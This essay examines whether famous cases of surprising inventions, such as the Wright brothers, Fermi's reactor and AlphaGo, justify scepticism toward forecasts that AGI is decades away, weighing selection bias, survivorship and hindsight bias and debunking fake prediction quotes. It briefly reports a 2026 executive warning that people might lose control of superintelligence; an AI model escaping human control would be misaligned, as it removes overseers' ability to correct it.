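# Historical surprises in technology timelines and the selection problem in citing them

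## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to judge it

When experts say that a dangerous technology is decades away, governments, companies and ordinary people have to decide how much to rely on that forecast and delay preparing. Some writers caution against relying heavily on such forecasts, citing inventions that arrived only a few years after leading scientists, or the inventors themselves, had called them impossible or distant. The usual examples are powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction (in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that cause further reactions), and writers often add spaceflight. Critics reply that people repeat these stories because they are surprising, that several are less clear than they sound, and that other technologies, fusion power above all, have not arrived despite decades of promises.

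Much of the recent argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and many researchers think it could be dangerous. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ enormously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of top AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median answer gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Because AGI has never been built, there are no past forecasts of its arrival that proved right. People use the history of older inventions instead, though Sarma and colleagues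 think historical analogies are of limited value for something without precedent.

The main cases have these dates:

| Technology | Dates |
|---|---|
| Powered flight | Remark that it was far off, 1901; first flight, 1903 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Sceptical remarks, 1933 and 1939; first reactor, 1942 |
| Artificial satellite | First launch, 1957 |
| Fusion power | Promised since the 1950s; no commercial plant yet |

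A collection of surprising arrivals would include flight and the reactor and leave out fusion, which has no arrival to be surprised by.

How much anyone can rely on "decades away" also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose preparing now uses 1 unit of resources, being caught unprepared loses 50, and preparation would prevent the whole loss. Preparing now is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If being caught unprepared loses only 5 units, the threshold rises to 20%. A person can sincerely believe that a technology is probably decades away and still put the chance of early arrival above either threshold.

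Sarma and colleagues set out the case against relying too heavily on this asymmetry. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, badly designed rules favour large firms over small ones, and nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged. These harms are diffuse and easy to underrate, and taken far enough, the asymmetry would justify almost any precaution. So it matters whether a story of surprise shows only that early arrival is possible or also indicates how probable it is.

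### What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

An AGI would do most intellectual work as well as capable people do, including playing chess, drafting contracts and planning experiments. A program that beats every chess player but can't do the other two is not an AGI. People disagree about the exact boundaries of the idea. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions commentators who deny that anyone will ever build an AGI, as well as Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI.

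Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. On this scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation. A system might therefore do a great deal of paid work and still fall short of their definition, or meet it and do little paid work.

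In this literature, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities for different dates, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080, with the remaining 20% for later or never. Someone with that timeline might tell a journalist that AGI is "about twenty years away", and the report would then omit the 10% chance that it arrives by 2030. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, lists fourteen common mistakes, including taking a single date from a forecast and ignoring the uncertainty around it.

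Another mistake on Ord's list is using the same words to forecast very different things. In the survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the gap may be real, because a capability can exist before anyone puts it to use, but Sarma and colleagues also count it as evidence that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. They add that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both turn out to be right. A reader has to know which event a forecast of AGI was about before calling it wrong or surprising.

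### Counting cases and scoring forecasters

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a whole class of cases. If 200 of every 1,000 new restaurants close within a year, the base rate of closure is 20%, and that is a sensible first guess at the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year if you know nothing else about it.

The set of past cases to which someone compares a new one is its *reference class*. For a new restaurant in an airport, the class might be all new restaurants or only those in airports, and the two could have quite different success rates. The choice is harder for AGI. If the class is "major inventions that somebody eventually built", every member arrived, and we can learn from it only how much warning there was. If the class is "technologies that serious people said were coming", it also includes fusion power and other technologies that people promised but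 have not delivered. Nobody has a neutral way to choose between these classes, and this causes much of the disagreement about surprise stories.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one of them happens, as good calibration would lead us to expect. If that event is a famous invention and people forget the other nine, they will remember the forecaster as the person who thought it unlikely. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) raises this possibility about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% a few years before he built the first reactor. One outcome cannot settle whether Fermi was well calibrated. Even ten forecasts are few, because if the events are independent and the 10% is exactly right, there is still about a 35% chance that none of them will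 happen (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, met two further problems when he looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The first is that scoring calibration requires numbers, and most of the old long-range forecasts he examined gave no degree of confidence. If half of a person's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but poorly calibrated if they were 90% confident. The second is that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Anyone who says "50%" before each toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the next toss.

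The problem is worse for AGI because there is no arrival date to score forecasts against. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will exceed a certain test score next year, may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future.

### How much a piece of evidence should move an opinion

The last tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90 of every 100 people who have an illness and for 10 of every 100 who do not. A positive result is nine times as probable for someone with the illness as for someone without it, so its likelihood ratio is 9.

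That does not make a person with a positive result 90% likely to be ill. Suppose the illness has a base rate of 1%. Among 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive; 990 are healthy, and 99 of them test positive too. So 9 of the 108 positive results, or one in twelve, belong to ill people. The rule behind this is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

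Here the odds of illness start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A test that came back positive for 90 of every 100 people, whether or not they were ill, would have a ratio of 1, so a positive result would leave the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounded. Something similar may be true of striking anecdotes.

### Four claims that one story can support

A writer who cites an inventor's mistaken forecast may be arguing for any of four conclusions, which need very different evidence.

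The most modest claim is that such surprises are possible. One true story is enough to prove this and to refute anyone who treats "the experts say it is far off" as a guarantee, as some people seem to. Ord says something close to this in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage Aird quotes. He writes that the doubts of eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it".

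Saying that such surprises are *common* is a claim about a base rate, which requires a reference class and a count. A handful of well-known cases provides neither. Aird makes this point with a likelihood ratio. The usual list shows that people who went looking for experts' mistakes found four good examples. The history of forecasts is so large that they would almost certainly have found four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the list barely helps distinguish between those two rates. Four cases drawn at random would distinguish between them much better.

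Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, offered a partial answer in a comment on Aird's post. He argued that even hand-picked cases set a minimum rate of surprises if the class they come from is small enough. If there have been only 100 really important inventions, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two that took almost everyone by surprise, then the rate is at least 2%. The argument holds if both stories are true and someone can say what makes an invention important without considering how surprising it was. But it gives only a minimum, so the real rate could be 2% or 60%.

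A stronger conclusion is that experts *err towards pessimism*, meaning that technologies tend to come sooner than experts say. Showing this requires counting mistakes in both directions, including technologies that came late or never. If the mistakes in each direction are about equal, there is no general reason to make an expert's middle date earlier. There may still be a reason to spread the probabilities more widely around that date, which would put more weight on both early and late arrival.

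Forecasters can easily seem pessimistic when they are not. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls. That forecast looks too pessimistic when the next roll is a 1, but the forecaster could not have done better. A historian who recorded only the last forecast before each 1 would wrongly conclude that dice players are consistently pessimistic.

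The die also illustrates the remaining conclusion, that *experts' sense of distance carries little information*. The player says "twenty" before every roll, so hearing it gives no clue whether the next roll is the one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, believes that something like this holds for experts who do not yet see how to build a thing. The test is again a likelihood ratio. Suppose experts call a technology "decades away" in 90% of the cases where it really is, and in 30% of the cases where it is less than five years off. The ratio is then 3, so their word is some evidence for a long wait. If they say it in 90% of both kinds of case, the ratio is 1 and their word is no evidence either way. Stories of surprise all come from cases where the technology was near, so even a large collection of them bears only on the percentage for near cases.

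People often confuse pessimistic forecasts with uninformative ones. If experts reliably predicted a wait twice as long as the real one, they would be badly pessimistic, but their forecasts would still be very useful because anyone could halve the predicted wait. If their predictions were unrelated to the real wait, there would be no such correction to make, and we would need to look for better evidence than the experts' feeling that the technology is far off.

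### The three views

Yudkowsky and Ord hold that major inventions have often looked distant, even to the people best placed to know, until shortly before they arrived, so an expert's "decades away" is a poor reason to put off preparing. Aird answers that the usual examples are few, less clear-cut than they sound and probably chosen because they fit the point, which makes them weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Those who take the opposite view point to fusion power and other technologies that people promised too early, and conclude that the record of bad forecasts gives no more reason to expect AGI soon than late. Aird largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusions but disputes how strongly these particular cases support them.

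## The argument that major inventions look distant until shortly before they arrive

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 essay to argue against the many AI researchers who were saying that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its dangers yet. Their view implied that people should wait until some event made it clear that AGI was near, but Yudkowsky thinks no such event will come. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes part of his reason: after the next breakthrough, we still won't know how many more we need.

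The "fire alarm" in the title comes from a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. In further trials, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. An alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. For AGI, he expects signs that people can argue about, like the smoke, but no alarm that makes it respectable to act. He uses the history of inventions to explain why the signs will stay arguable.

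### Why "decades away" may carry little information

Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear. He says this is true for the general public, for scientists outside the leading project and often for scientists inside it. His examples of insiders are Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Among outsiders, he says, some esteemed intellectuals still called flight impossible four years after the first aeroplane flew, and most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

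Looking back, anyone can pick out signs that flight was coming. Yudkowsky attributes this to *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. People at the time didn't know which signs mattered. They heard enthusiasts promising big changes and sober scientists dismissing them, and he suspects both groups had been saying much the same thing decades earlier. The best forecasters may have been those who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along, and nobody would have had a reason to single them out.

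He thinks "fifty years" usually means roughly "I don't see how to do the thing", and that not seeing how feels the same fifty years before the event as two years before it. He grants that such estimates are sometimes right, since people also called powered flight decades away when it was decades away. But he objects that they would have said the same thing whether it was near or far.

Part of the explanation is that an invention arrives when the people who know most about it can build it, while most experts judge how far off it is by what they themselves know. Yudkowsky imagines physicists who still felt nuclear power was fifty years off while Fermi's reactor was already running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi no longer felt that way three months before the reactor ran, because he had seen all the results and knew how to build it. So insiders can sometimes see an invention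 coming, but Yudkowsky thinks even they can rarely predict the timing confidently more than a year or two ahead. An AI researcher who expects AGI later than Yudkowsky does objected in the comments that this reasoning isn't probabilistic enough, because if nobody outside can see any sign of a nearly finished project, that is at least weak evidence that there isn't one.

Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Physicists in 1933 split atoms laboriously, by bombarding them with other particles, and Yudkowsky suggests that talk of atomic power may have sounded to them like a failure to appreciate how hard the work was. He asked people on Twitter how many years ago the whole AI research community could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student can now do in a week. The most common answer was five. The poll was informal, he didn't know the respondents'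 credentials, and it measured how quickly hard things become easy, which may differ from how quickly impossible things become possible. It still suggests that the difficulty researchers have with their current work is a poor guide to when an invention will arrive.

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that most claims that AGI is far away or near don't come from any model of progress. He describes a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other concerned Winograd schemas, test sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs had recently scored 50–60% on these, and the panellist was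 confident that they would not reach 80–90% in two years. Within months a paper reported results of up to 70%, so the prediction had not been disproved when Yudkowsky wrote.

He argues that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should readily be able to name easier feats that will still be impossible in two. This is a fair test of confidence, but the silence proves less than he thinks, because he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing. Answering that requires knowing exactly where the limit of what is achievable lies. Someone can be sure that a very hard task won't be finished in two years without knowing which is the easiest task that won't be finished either.

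The argument also applies to confident predictions that AGI is close. If nobody can time major inventions more than a year or two ahead, a firm forecast of 2030 is as suspect as a firm forecast of 2070. On its own, the argument justifies widening the range of a forecast but not moving its median earlier.

### The weaker claims of Ord and Russell

Ord makes a weaker claim in *The Precipice* (2020): eminent scientists' doubts justify scepticism but not betting our lives. He doesn't say that experts' sense of distance is uninformative. Aird points out in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that Ord also includes several qualifications in his footnotes, including Fermi's figure of 10%. Nor does Ord predict that AGI will come early. In a podcast interview, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that people create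 something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, is mainly answering people who say that such AI is impossible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he retells how Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and how the physicist Leo Szilard read about it at breakfast, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The problem, he writes, went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". He concludes that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake. He compares AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

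"Essentially solved" is an overstatement, because the first reactor ran nine years later. Anyone who had heard Szilard's idea in 1933 and taken it seriously would have had years to prepare. The story is therefore better evidence against the claim that something can't be done than against the claim that it won't be done soon, and Russell thought in 2019 that success within the next few years was quite unlikely. Russell's second example is from AI. The program AlphaGo beat leading champions at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Some experts had not expected this until 2097, if ever.

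In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell answers the objection that AGI is far off with an argument that doesn't depend on history. He says that when to start worrying depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because we can't say in advance how much time we need. Yudkowsky opens his own list of reasons with a similar example, which he credits to Russell, in which aliens are due to land in thirty years. The argument holds even if the experts are exactly right about the date, and it gives us reason to prepare for AGI whether or not Wright and Fermi were bad forecasters.

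### What each version would need as evidence

One true case is enough for Russell's moral, as long as a leading authority called something impossible and other people then did it.

Ord's argument needs only a rough estimate of how often confident denials by eminent scientists turn out wrong. If the rate is one in twenty, such a denial is an excellent reason for scepticism, but the 5% chance that it is wrong is still well above the 2% at which preparation became worthwhile in the earlier example. With those stakes, a critic would have to show that such denials fail less than 2% of the time. Hand-picked stories can't establish the rate, but they make it harder to assume that it is practically zero.

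Yudkowsky's claim needs much more evidence. To find out whether "I don't see how to do it" feels the same fifty years before an invention as two years before it, someone would have to collect what experts said perhaps fifty, twenty, ten and two years before each invention, and see whether their estimates of the remaining time shrank as it approached. The remarks of Wright and Fermi come only from the last few years before the events. For earlier periods, Yudkowsky has only the general observation that people also called flight decades away when it really was decades away, with no dates or counts. His words "very often" and "usually" are claims about frequency, so Aird's objection to hand-picked examples applies to them too.

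A commenter on Aird's post offered a better defence of the strong version. Even if Fermi's 10% was perfectly calibrated, it shows that he lacked most of the information needed to tell whether a chain reaction was possible, only a few years before he ran one. This supports Yudkowsky's explanation of why experts can't see inventions coming, although it is still one case.

### How writers use the stories in 2025 and 2026

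Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to Fermi in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They write that Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions, then called them a remote possibility, and then put the chance at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

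Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can sometimes recognise that a technology is possible before everyone else does, as Szilard did, and that even a great expert's first intuition is often a poor guide to drastic change. Neither conclusion is about how many years remain. They reject the lesson that every remote possibility of death deserves worry, since a small enough chance would not be worth thinking about. They also credit Fermi with having the argument and changing his behaviour while there was still time.

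In a footnote, they answer the defence that Fermi may have reasoned that the Earth would already have blown up if chain reactions were possible. They reply that people can always find arguments at least that plausible against things that are true, and that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. The point about engineers is sound physics, but the point about plausible arguments relies on hindsight, because people can find equally plausible arguments against things that are false.

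*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same online material, describes how suddenly the reactor's behaviour changed. Each time Fermi's team added uranium and graphite bricks, they raised the *multiplication factor*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A hundred rounds after an initial burst of neutrons, a pile with a factor of 0.99 would have about 37% as many neutrons as at the start (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a pile with a factor of 1.01 would have about 2.7 times as many. After a thousand rounds, the first would have almost none and the second about 21,000 times as many. Until very late, an onlooker would have seen only a warm heap of bricks, but Fermi knew which number to watch and could tell that the threshold was getting closer. The example fits Yudkowsky's point about insiders and outsiders, and also shows that someone with the right measurement can get warning.

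Other writers in 2026 have taken different lessons from nuclear history. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* says many people now compare warnings about AI with those of the atomic scientists of the 1940s, who wanted international control of a weapon that already existed. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, to argue that scientists have influence and therefore responsibility. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts a conversation in which Russell said the head of an AI company had told him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", a reference to the 1986 reactor accident. That executive seems to expect a catastrophe to serve as the fire alarm. Yudkowsky doubted in 2017 that any sign would work that way, because he thought institutions that had mishandled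 all the earlier warnings would probably mishandle the next one.

The emphasis has probably changed partly because fewer leading figures now say "decades". In 2017 Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on dismissing fears of AGI even when only the last piece was missing. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, had predicted something closer to this. It projected that once prestigious scientists publicly called AGI plausible within two to six decades, policy-makers would begin to respond, as they had to ozone-damaging chemicals in the late 1970s. Some American politicians have responded to the recent warnings by calling for a pause, though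 agreeing on one is much harder.

Yudkowsky was therefore partly wrong about how prominent people would behave, although he did allow that blatant signs might make it acceptable to say "10 years". His claim that no sign will settle the matter has held up better, since experts still disagree about how close AGI is and even about what would count as AGI. His reasoning about insiders now gives some support to the people who say "soon", because if anyone can see AGI coming a year or two ahead, it is the people with access to the leading projects. But outsiders can't check what those people have seen, and executives have commercial reasons to say AGI is close.

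## The objection that the examples were chosen for being surprising

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird disputes Ord and Yudkowsky's evidence but says that the case for working on AI safety now can rest on other arguments. Ord and Yudkowsky both give a few famous cases a prominent place, and a reader could easily think that these cases show how often experts get technology wrong. Aird also doubts details of the stories, but his objection to how the two writers chose them would hold even if every story were true.

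Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all draw on the same small set of examples: Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction, the wider development of nuclear weapons, and the Wright brothers. The first three concern nuclear technology and fall within about twelve years, so the set covers only two inventions.

Aird can only guess how the writers found their examples. They may have searched for forecasts that suited their point, or already known of them from similar searches by themselves or people around them. They may also have known many old forecasts and mentioned the ones that fitted. He suspects that Yudkowsky's essay influenced Ord. Whichever guess is right, each forecast was listed because it had failed, and the list doesn't show how many others succeeded.

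People on the other side of the debate also choose examples that suit their case. In 2019, Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible were purely anecdotal. Writers listed old forecasts that now look prescient if they thought it feasible, or ones that failed badly if they thought it hopeless. Either list is easy to compile when there are enough old forecasts to choose from.

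### Why four failures fit very different records

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 statements in which an expert said that some technology was impossible or far off. A writer who wants four failed predictions and keeps reading until four turn up will find them whether 10 of the statements proved wrong or 500 did.

Different ways of looking at the same archive would give very different evidence:

| What someone observes | Chance with the good record (10 wrong) | Chance with the bad record (500 wrong) | Likelihood ratio |
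|---|---|---|---|
| A search of the whole archive turns up four failures | certain | certain | 1 |
| One statement picked at random is wrong | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| Twenty picked at random include at least four failures | about 1 in 44,000 | almost certain | about 44,000 |
| Four picked at random are all wrong | about 1 in 200 million | about 1 in 16 | about 12 million |

The same four quotations could therefore be worthless or overwhelming as evidence, depending on how someone found them. Someone reading the archive in random order would need about 364 statements, on average, to reach the fourth failure in the good record, and only about 8 in the bad one. Finding four failures in eight statements would be alarming evidence about experts. But a list of famous mistakes usually omits how many statements its compiler read, and without that number, four failures are hardly evidence at all.

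The quality of the examples might still be evidence of how many failures there were to choose from. A collector with only 10 failures has to use doubtful ones that a collector with 500 could leave out. Aird tentatively suggests that when three careful writers keep using the same rather murky cases, this is weak evidence that clear-cut failures are hard to find. He admits that he hasn't searched for better ones himself, and he thinks it more likely that the writers influenced one another. That seems right to me, because people repeat good stories they have heard, so the repetition is little evidence of how many other examples exist.

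How much the cases should change someone's mind also depends on what that person already believed. Aird thinks they should not change many people's minds much, except for those who assumed that experts are almost certainly right. He grants that many people do assume this and credits Ord and Yudkowsky with usefully arguing against it.

### The dismissals that nobody repeats

Unlike the imaginary collector, who has the whole archive, real collectors work from what people remember, and people have little reason to remember a correct dismissal. If an engineer said in 1900 that a particular flying or tunnelling machine would never work, and nobody has built it since, the engineer was right. But there is no first flight to commemorate and no famous inventor whose biography might quote the engineer. This is *survivorship bias*, the distortion that comes from seeing only the cases that survived,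 which here are the technologies that somebody eventually built.

Correct dismissals of technologies that later succeeded tend to be forgotten too. Anyone who said in 1850 that powered flight was at least forty years away was right, but people telling the story of the Wright brothers have little reason to mention that prediction.

Suppose people keep repeating half of all wrong dismissals but only one in 200 of the correct ones. From the good record, with its 10 failures and 990 successes, they would remember 5 failures and about 5 successes. A historian who studied every remembered statement would conclude that experts were right about half the time, when they had been right 99% of the time. To find the true rate, the historian would have to go back to a source such as old journals and count the dismissals there without selecting among them.

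A company can overestimate one technology and underestimate another, but a given collection of examples may include only one of those mistakes. According to IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, the American telephone company AT&T wildly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, an early video telephone, and wildly underestimated demand for mobile phones. Someone collecting short-sighted dismissals would include only the mistake about mobile phones.

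Survivorship barely weakens Ord's argument, because even the 1% in the good record might be too high for some dangers. It is a much bigger problem for Yudkowsky's claim about what happens "very often".

### How knowing the outcome changes the story

Readers already know how the surviving cases ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the classic experiments on how this knowledge affects judgement.

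Fischhoff gave people a passage of about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, with four possible outcomes. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A "before" group read only the passage. Four "after" groups read the same passage with a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. In one version of the experiment 100 students in Jerusalem took part, 20 in each group, with these average answers:

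| Outcome | Students who heard no outcome | Students who heard that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The students thought the passage had pointed more strongly to whichever outcome they heard, true or false. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons, and the estimated probability of the reported outcome rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. The distortion should therefore be greatest for events like an invention that nearly everyone had doubted.

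Knowing the outcome also changes how relevant people judge the evidence to be. Participants rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among those told that the British won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won.

Fischhoff considered that raising the estimate might be reasonable, because learning how a war ended can teach someone about wars of that kind. So in a second experiment he told 80 statistics students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, participants overestimated what other people had known without being told the outcome. The mistake is failing to notice how much the answer has changed one's view.

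FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. But the bias has turned up in many other settings, including medical diagnosis, court cases and the evaluation of patents, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

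Hindsight bias doesn't always take the same form. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcome than they had before. Yet they also remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. A person can therefore be surprised by an event and still misremember having half expected it.

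Hindsight bias makes old dismissals of new technologies look foolish. Readers who know that aeroplanes fly and reactors run find it hard to see how strong the reasons for doubt were, so they judge the experts too harshly. Each story then seems to be stronger evidence against expert judgement than it is.

Hindsight bias also makes the breakthroughs look foreseeable. Yudkowsky, who had described the Gurkha experiment in an earlier essay, *Hindsight bias*, makes this point in his essay on fire alarms. If the signs before 1903 or 1942 look clear now, it is natural to expect that the signs of AGI will look clear beforehand. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* describes the danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

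Much of what looks foreseeable in retrospect is *that* a technology would come, which is easier to foresee than *when*. Yudkowsky (2021) says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people predicted nuclear weapons and flight, but not for 1945 and 1903. Some said the technology was fifty years away when it was two years away, and others said decades too early that it was about to arrive. He therefore allows for errors in both directions, although the famous stories are only about technologies that arrived sooner than predicted.

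Telling people about hindsight bias does almost nothing to reduce it, according to the same fifty-year review, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* gives some support to this. Participants gave an outcome 58.85% on average when they judged it with hindsight, and 49.22% when the instructions then asked them to judge it with foresight. A dismissal written before the event could help in the same way, provided somebody really made it, because it records what an informed person believed without knowing the answer. This is perhaps the best reason to keep telling surprise stories.

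### Predictions that nobody made

Many of the best-known failed predictions were made up. USENIX's *Who said that?* preserves a slide from a computing conference that lists five well-known failed predictions. Three of them are probably falsely attributed: that the world needs five computers, that 640K of memory is enough for anybody, and that everything that can be invented has been invented. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Kevin Maney, a *USA Today* journalist, checked about half a dozen such quotations that circulate in the technology industry and found that only one was legitimate.

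The patent story has the longest history. In the usual version, Charles Duell, the head of the United States Patent Office, announced in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Samuel Sass, a former General Electric librarian, recalls in *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989) that a sceptical scientist at the company asked him about an official who had supposedly resigned because nothing remained to invent. Sass learned that Eber Jeffery had already investigated the story in a study published in 1940 and found no evidence that any such official existed.

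Jeffery did find a possible origin for the story. In 1843 an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, told Congress that the progress of invention seemed to foretell "that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was using a rhetorical flourish to describe how fast the number of patents was growing, and in the same report he discussed where he expected more patents. He resigned two years later, citing private business.

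Duell's case is even weaker. Sass read Duell's 1899 report, in which Duell asked Congress to improve the patent system and reported that annual patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899. According to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, Duell said in 1902 that all earlier advances would look insignificant beside those of the new century.

Sass also traced how the quotation spread. In 1985 the American corporation TRW printed it in magazine advertisements, next to a dismissal of atomic power attributed to the physicist Robert Millikan. When Sass asked TRW for the original source, the company referred him to two books of mistaken predictions, published in 1981 and 1984. The later book cited the earlier one, which gave no source. The attribution to Duell is older than both books, and Popik traces it in print back to 1976. Nobody in this chain seems to have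 checked the 1899 report, which is only a few pages long.

Later researchers have found possible sources for the quotation. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole (2023) cites a story in an 1883 electrical journal about a patent examiner who decided, some forty years earlier, that human inventiveness had reached its limit and took up portrait painting instead. O'Toole doubts the story because it appeared so long after the supposed event and lacks detail. In *You can quote them*, Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, describes an 1899 joke from the magazine *Punch* in which an office boy says that nobody needs to examine patents any more, in exactly the words now attributed to Duell. Shapiro also found an official report from about the time Duell took office, which said that some people had expected the 1876 world's fair to convince inventors that nothing remained to be done, but that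 the fair had stimulated invention instead. The joke and the report's account of this mistaken fear may have merged into a sincere opinion attributed to Duell.

Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was "a world market for about five computers", an estimate that would have been right for about ten years. Shapiro's *Our Daily Bleg* gives IBM's explanation that the story began with a remark about a single machine, the IBM 701. In April 1953 Watson's son told shareholders that the company had taken plans for the 701 to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had come back with 18. Shapiro's earliest record of the famous version was the same 1981 book that printed the patent story, although the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had already credited Watson with a similar estimate in 1965.

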